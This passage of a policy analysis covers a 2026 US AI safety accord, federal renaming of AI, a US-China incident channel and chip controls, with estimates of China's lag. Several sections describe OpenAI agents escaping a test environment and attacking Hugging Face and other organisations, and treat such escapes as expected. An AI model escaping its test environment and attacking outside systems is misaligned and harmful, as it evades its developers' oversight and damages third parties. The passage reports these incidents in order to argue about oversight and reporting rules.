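The accord covers training as well as release, while European law arguably doesn't cover the training of a model that is not yet on the market. The clause on hacking is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. The board committee is also useful because, under OpenAI's own framework, the safety advisers report to the chief executive, who wants to launch the product.

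The outside audit has two weaknesses. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to meet regularly and work out standards. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor. An auditor who visits once a year would also see much less than the embedded evaluators Amodei wanted.

If a signatory's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's did in July, the developer would have broken its promise about hacking. Its internal team should then find the fault, the auditor should confirm the repair, and the board committee should make sure the repair is made. None of the four layers requires the developer to tell the victim, the government or the public, or to stop training in the meantime. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that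 the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new legal requirements.

A breach of the accord might still have some legal consequences, because American regulators can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices. Otherwise a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment, and only if the breach is discovered. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton can put pressure on the companies, but the accord gives him no penalty to threaten. The accord is a voluntary pledge, level 2 on the five-step scale, because it sets no result that would oblige a company to act in a specified way.

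### Renaming the technology

Trump also signed an order on 29 September requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of SI within 60 days. The White House's explanation, which The Western Journal reproduces, is that today's systems do much more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

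The new federal name for AI, "super intelligence", makes safety debates harder to follow. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, which OpenAI wants to limit and some legislators want to ban. The federal term covers all AI, including spam filters. A reader could mistake a ban on superintelligence for a ban on the whole industry, or conclude from official documents that superintelligence already exists and is fairly harmless. Few politicians would want to come second in super intelligence, so the name also favours those arguing for faster deployment.

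### Prospects for a federal law

The Western Journal reports that the accord leaves open whether to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Once Democrats take control of Congress in January, Johnson's opposition to a moratorium will matter less than Trump's, because Trump can veto one and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house.

A bill that turns the accord into law therefore probably has the best chance of any safety bill. Trump and six of the largest companies would find it hard to call its contents unworkable. The bill would have to settle who counts as independent, what an auditor may see, who receives the report and what the penalty for a breach is, all of which the accord leaves open. It could raise the promises from level 2 to level 4 without slowing anyone down. Amodei's proposals for a waiting period and a power to stop training runs would face much more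 resistance, since both limit pace directly.

Congress may find it easier to agree on restricting China. A handful of bills to cut China's access to advanced chips were already advancing in early December, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

### How Chinese commentators read the call to slow down

Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, responded to the American debate by quoting experts, whose remarks Sputnik relays. They thought the companies that wanted to slow down and the officials who refused both aimed to hold China back. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the warnings a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they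 keep running."

Ma was partly wrong, since OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training that autumn. But the suspicion has a basis in Amodei's own essay, in which he asked Washington to tighten chip controls and crack down on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. He wanted democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan in which China first loses access to chips and America then slows down by less than its lead.

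These experts do not speak for the government, although a Party newspaper is unlikely to print views that Beijing dislikes. They asked for closer coordination among the major economies and for "open, inclusive governance". This fits China's long-standing preference for the United Nations, where it has a Security Council veto and the support of many developing countries. Amodei's plan starts instead with an agreement among democracies, so China would join only after others had written the rules.

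Altman and Amodei warned the Security Council about the risks of AI at a briefing on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. The council could not check a training run in California or Hangzhou unless Washington and Beijing both agreed to admit inspectors.

### One agreement with two names

Xi was in Washington that week. Before he arrived, Bessent said the United States was open to talks on "avoiding shared risks", and he had called for joint guardrails to keep powerful models away from dangerous groups that no state controls. He expected to discuss open models as well as closed ones. Limits on open models would affect China more, because most of its leading developers let anyone, including such groups, download their best models. The two countries' technology is also harder to separate than their officials suggest in speeches. The Korea Times cites a Reuters report that a US government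 website ran on a model from Alibaba, a company the FBI had accused of "malicious" copying from Anthropic.

Washington and Beijing gave separate accounts of the summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the White House account, in which the two sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" and to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". They also agreed to hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on its risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Reuters reported that Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term.

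The difference is mostly vanity, but it could matter in a text that has to define its subject. Both sides could later cite the title, one to argue that the talks cover only systems far beyond human ability and the other to argue that they cover all AI.

The two accounts are closer on substance. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and faster work on military crisis communications. Neither account includes a limit on how fast anyone trains a model.

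### What an incident channel needs

Berkowitz notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to reveal. The comparison is also partly misleading, because governments own their missiles and usually know when one is launched, while an AI incident is likely to begin inside a private company, which may not notice it at once.

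If an American developer's agent escaped its test environment and got into the control system of a port in Ningbo, the developer would have to discover what happened and tell a federal official before Washington could warn Beijing. It has no general federal duty to do so. California requires a report to the state, but state officials would then have to pass it on. Chinese companies must report illegal output from public services, but the country's rules on generative AI exempt models in internal use. Both governments are therefore likely to miss incidents during testing, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A reporting duty would help but would not be enough, since even with such a duty in place, the European Commission learned of some cases from the press.

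The two governments also need a threshold for using the channel. OpenAI alone had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents by late October, and if the channel carried every such case, officials would soon stop reading the messages. If it had been reserved for incidents that caused deaths, it would probably have gone unused all summer. A workable rule might require an alert when an agent has entered critical infrastructure in the other country, or when its developer cannot stop it.

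Engineers in Ningbo would want to learn from the message when the agent got in, which weakness it used and how to shut it out. But those details could also help Chinese intelligence attack other ports that have the same weakness, and might reveal how the developer trains its agents. Companies will be slow to report anything they expect a competitor to read. The governments would have to agree on what a developer must tell its own officials and what those officials may pass on. The recipient would also have to promise to use the information only for defence, which nobody could fully verify.

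The alert's most important statement would be that nobody ordered the attack. A government that had ordered it would say the same, so the recipient needs a reason to believe it. Regular reports of small incidents might provide one, because officials would know what such failures normally look like and would notice a suspicious one. This is also a reason not to set the reporting threshold too high.

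The scheme works poorly for open models. If someone in a third country runs a downloaded Chinese model and it attacks an American bank, Beijing and the developer may know nothing about it. The channel could still help the two governments rule each other out as the attacker.

### Bessent's speech, new chip controls and Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes them at some length. He expected the two countries to share what they had learned about testing advanced models before release and about "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said the dialogue was also meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He confirmed that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for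 serious incidents, and warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. The quoted remarks set no limit on pace.

"Human judgment" is about as vague as Xi's "human control", since neither man specified whose judgement or control he meant. The exchange on testing is more concrete, but each side can share only part of its testing. The main American tests under Trump's June order are secret and measure a model's skill at cyberattacks, so officials are unlikely to hand them to China. Chinese tests before filing mostly cover political content, so they are of little use to an American evaluator. Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, or hides its behaviour from the people who monitor it, would be a better place to start.

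According to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026), Bessent wanted America to depend less on Chinese imports and said this did not "reflect hostility". Chinese ambassador Xie Feng replied that both countries would gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation.

Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had got round earlier export controls by renting computing power outside China, in places such as Malaysia. Lin explains in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the rule covers certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. In guidance of 1 December, the department gave some operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission and promised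 to consider requests case by case.

Mint cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that rented foreign computing makes up nearly a quarter of China's computing supply and smuggled chips another fifth. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stocks of chips and other income, but smaller developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot have neither. Lin reports that Zhipu's next flagship model, due in November, might slip into 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing.

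This was a much larger slowdown than any American company had accepted for itself. The rule doesn't necessarily contradict the dialogue, since rivals can warn each other of accidents while trying to hold each other back, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades. But it gives Chinese officials a practical reason to interpret "pacing" as containment. It also strengthens the case for what Xi calls autonomously controllable AI. Analysts told Lin that Huawei's chips could fill part of the gap by 2027.

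The chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Global Times (2026), citing the official news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi asked both countries to strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It reports no remark by Trump about AI. It also reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule.

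Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the AI dialogue. The Global Times account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel, so the meeting does not show that the session promised for November took place. At most, it shows that Xi still wanted to discuss AI three days after the new controls.

### How far behind is China?

Trump's case against pacing depends on the prediction that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will pass them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines this prediction and concludes that a slowdown is "more compatible with sustaining the US lead" than many people think, even without an agreement with China.

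Its estimates come from two sources. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. IFP starts from the top American developers' computing power, which is about 16 times that of their Chinese rivals. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, but IFP estimates that distillation reduces it by about 6.5 months. By these estimates, China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

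ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" to "distillation", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides distilling, a Chinese developer can copy proven methods, buy training data a few months later at a fraction of the price, read research blogs, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk suspects that all this together is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. It also adds two months to America's lead, because Epoch uses public release dates and American companies often keep their best models internal for months.

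American developers are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic reports early evidence that its new defences reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but expects attackers to find ways round them. Code is especially hard to protect, because customers can't use a coding agent without seeing what it does.

### Two ways to slow down

One way to slow down is to hold finished models back from the public. In ChinaTalk's example, learning from American models saves China about six months, and American companies delay their releases by an extra six months. Chinese developers then wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries may hardly change.

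A simplified version shows how far this can go. Assume that a Chinese developer matches an American model 6.5 months after its release, by studying it, or 13 months after the American company trained it, by working alone, whichever comes first. If the Americans hold the model for *D* months, the Chinese match it this long after release:

Public lead = the smaller of 6.5 and (13 − *D*)

| American delay before release | China matches the model after training | China matches the model after release |
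|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 9 months | 13 months | 4 months |
| 13 months | 13 months | At the same time |

A six-month delay leaves the Americans' public lead unchanged and nearly doubles their true lead. Beyond 6.5 months, the public lead begins to shrink because Chinese developers can reach the same level on their own.

But this policy does not limit the pace of development, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. The company can still use the unreleased model to build the next one, and its agents can still escape from a test. Delaying release would protect the American lead well but do little about the dangers that led Amodei and Altman to ask for a slowdown.

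The other way is to restrict what goes into development, for instance computing power. ChinaTalk thinks this would cost "a chunk of the US lead" but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability needs several times as much computing. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, and every doubling is worth the same, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. American developers who gave up half their computing for good would in time lose that much of the lead they would have without drafting. The result then depends on how drafting works:

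| American advantage in computing | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting recovers a fixed 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8-fold | 9.75 months | About 5 months | 3.25 months |
| 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

The column for half is probably closer to the truth, because a follower has less to learn as it catches up. The new chip rule would also push the ratio back up. But a cut of three quarters could still erase the lead under the less favourable assumption, so the claim that America can slow down safely holds for moderate restrictions but not for all restrictions.

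### Assumptions and objections

All of these figures are based on the assumption that computing will translate into capability as it did in the past. If AI takes over most of the work of building its successors, a six-month lead could grow very quickly, and losing it even briefly could be decisive. That is the best argument for Trump's position, but it is awkward for him because it depends on the same runaway process that Amodei considers too dangerous for any company to start.

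The release example also works only if every leading American developer waits. If one releases early, Chinese developers can learn from that model and the delay achieves little. The example also assumes that Chinese developers learn mainly from released models. Thieves can steal weights or research notes before a launch, so a long delay makes security inside the company more important.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, draws the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him saying that America is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." His estimate is reasonable. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* forecasts that the crackdown on chips and distillation will widen the gap to as much as nine months. But if every month counts equally, no lead would ever be large enough to justify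 using some of it for safety work.

Other evidence looks better for China. Sputnik cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. A small difference in test scores can take many months to close, particularly near the top of a scale. In June Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, and Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long". Both meant catching up with an existing model. Chinese developers have been more modest about overtaking American companies. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that in January Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20 per cent chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

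China could also win the race without having the best model. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay from Astral Codex Ten, argues that China is most likely to lead in applications such as robots, drones and factories. If so, a pause at the frontier would give China time to put slightly weaker AI to better use. This objection to pacing has some force for weapons. But pacing restricts the training of new models, and American factories and the air force could keep adopting existing ones as fast as they liked.

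The length of a slowdown matters most. OpenAI's 11 days and Anthropic's six weeks are much shorter than a lead of six or seven months, so on these estimates neither would let China overtake. Amodei hoped in September for an extra year or two, which is longer than the lead. He acknowledged that if America slows down by more than its lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". His plan therefore works only if China slows down too, because it agrees to, has less American work to follow, or runs short of chips.

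Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with pacing, and none had a clear answer. She thinks the fear of losing to China rests on Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. If she is right, a wider lead will not change the policy, and the new chip rule will give the United States extra time without any agreement to use it. An administration that disagreed could say how large a lead it would need to accept a slowdown.
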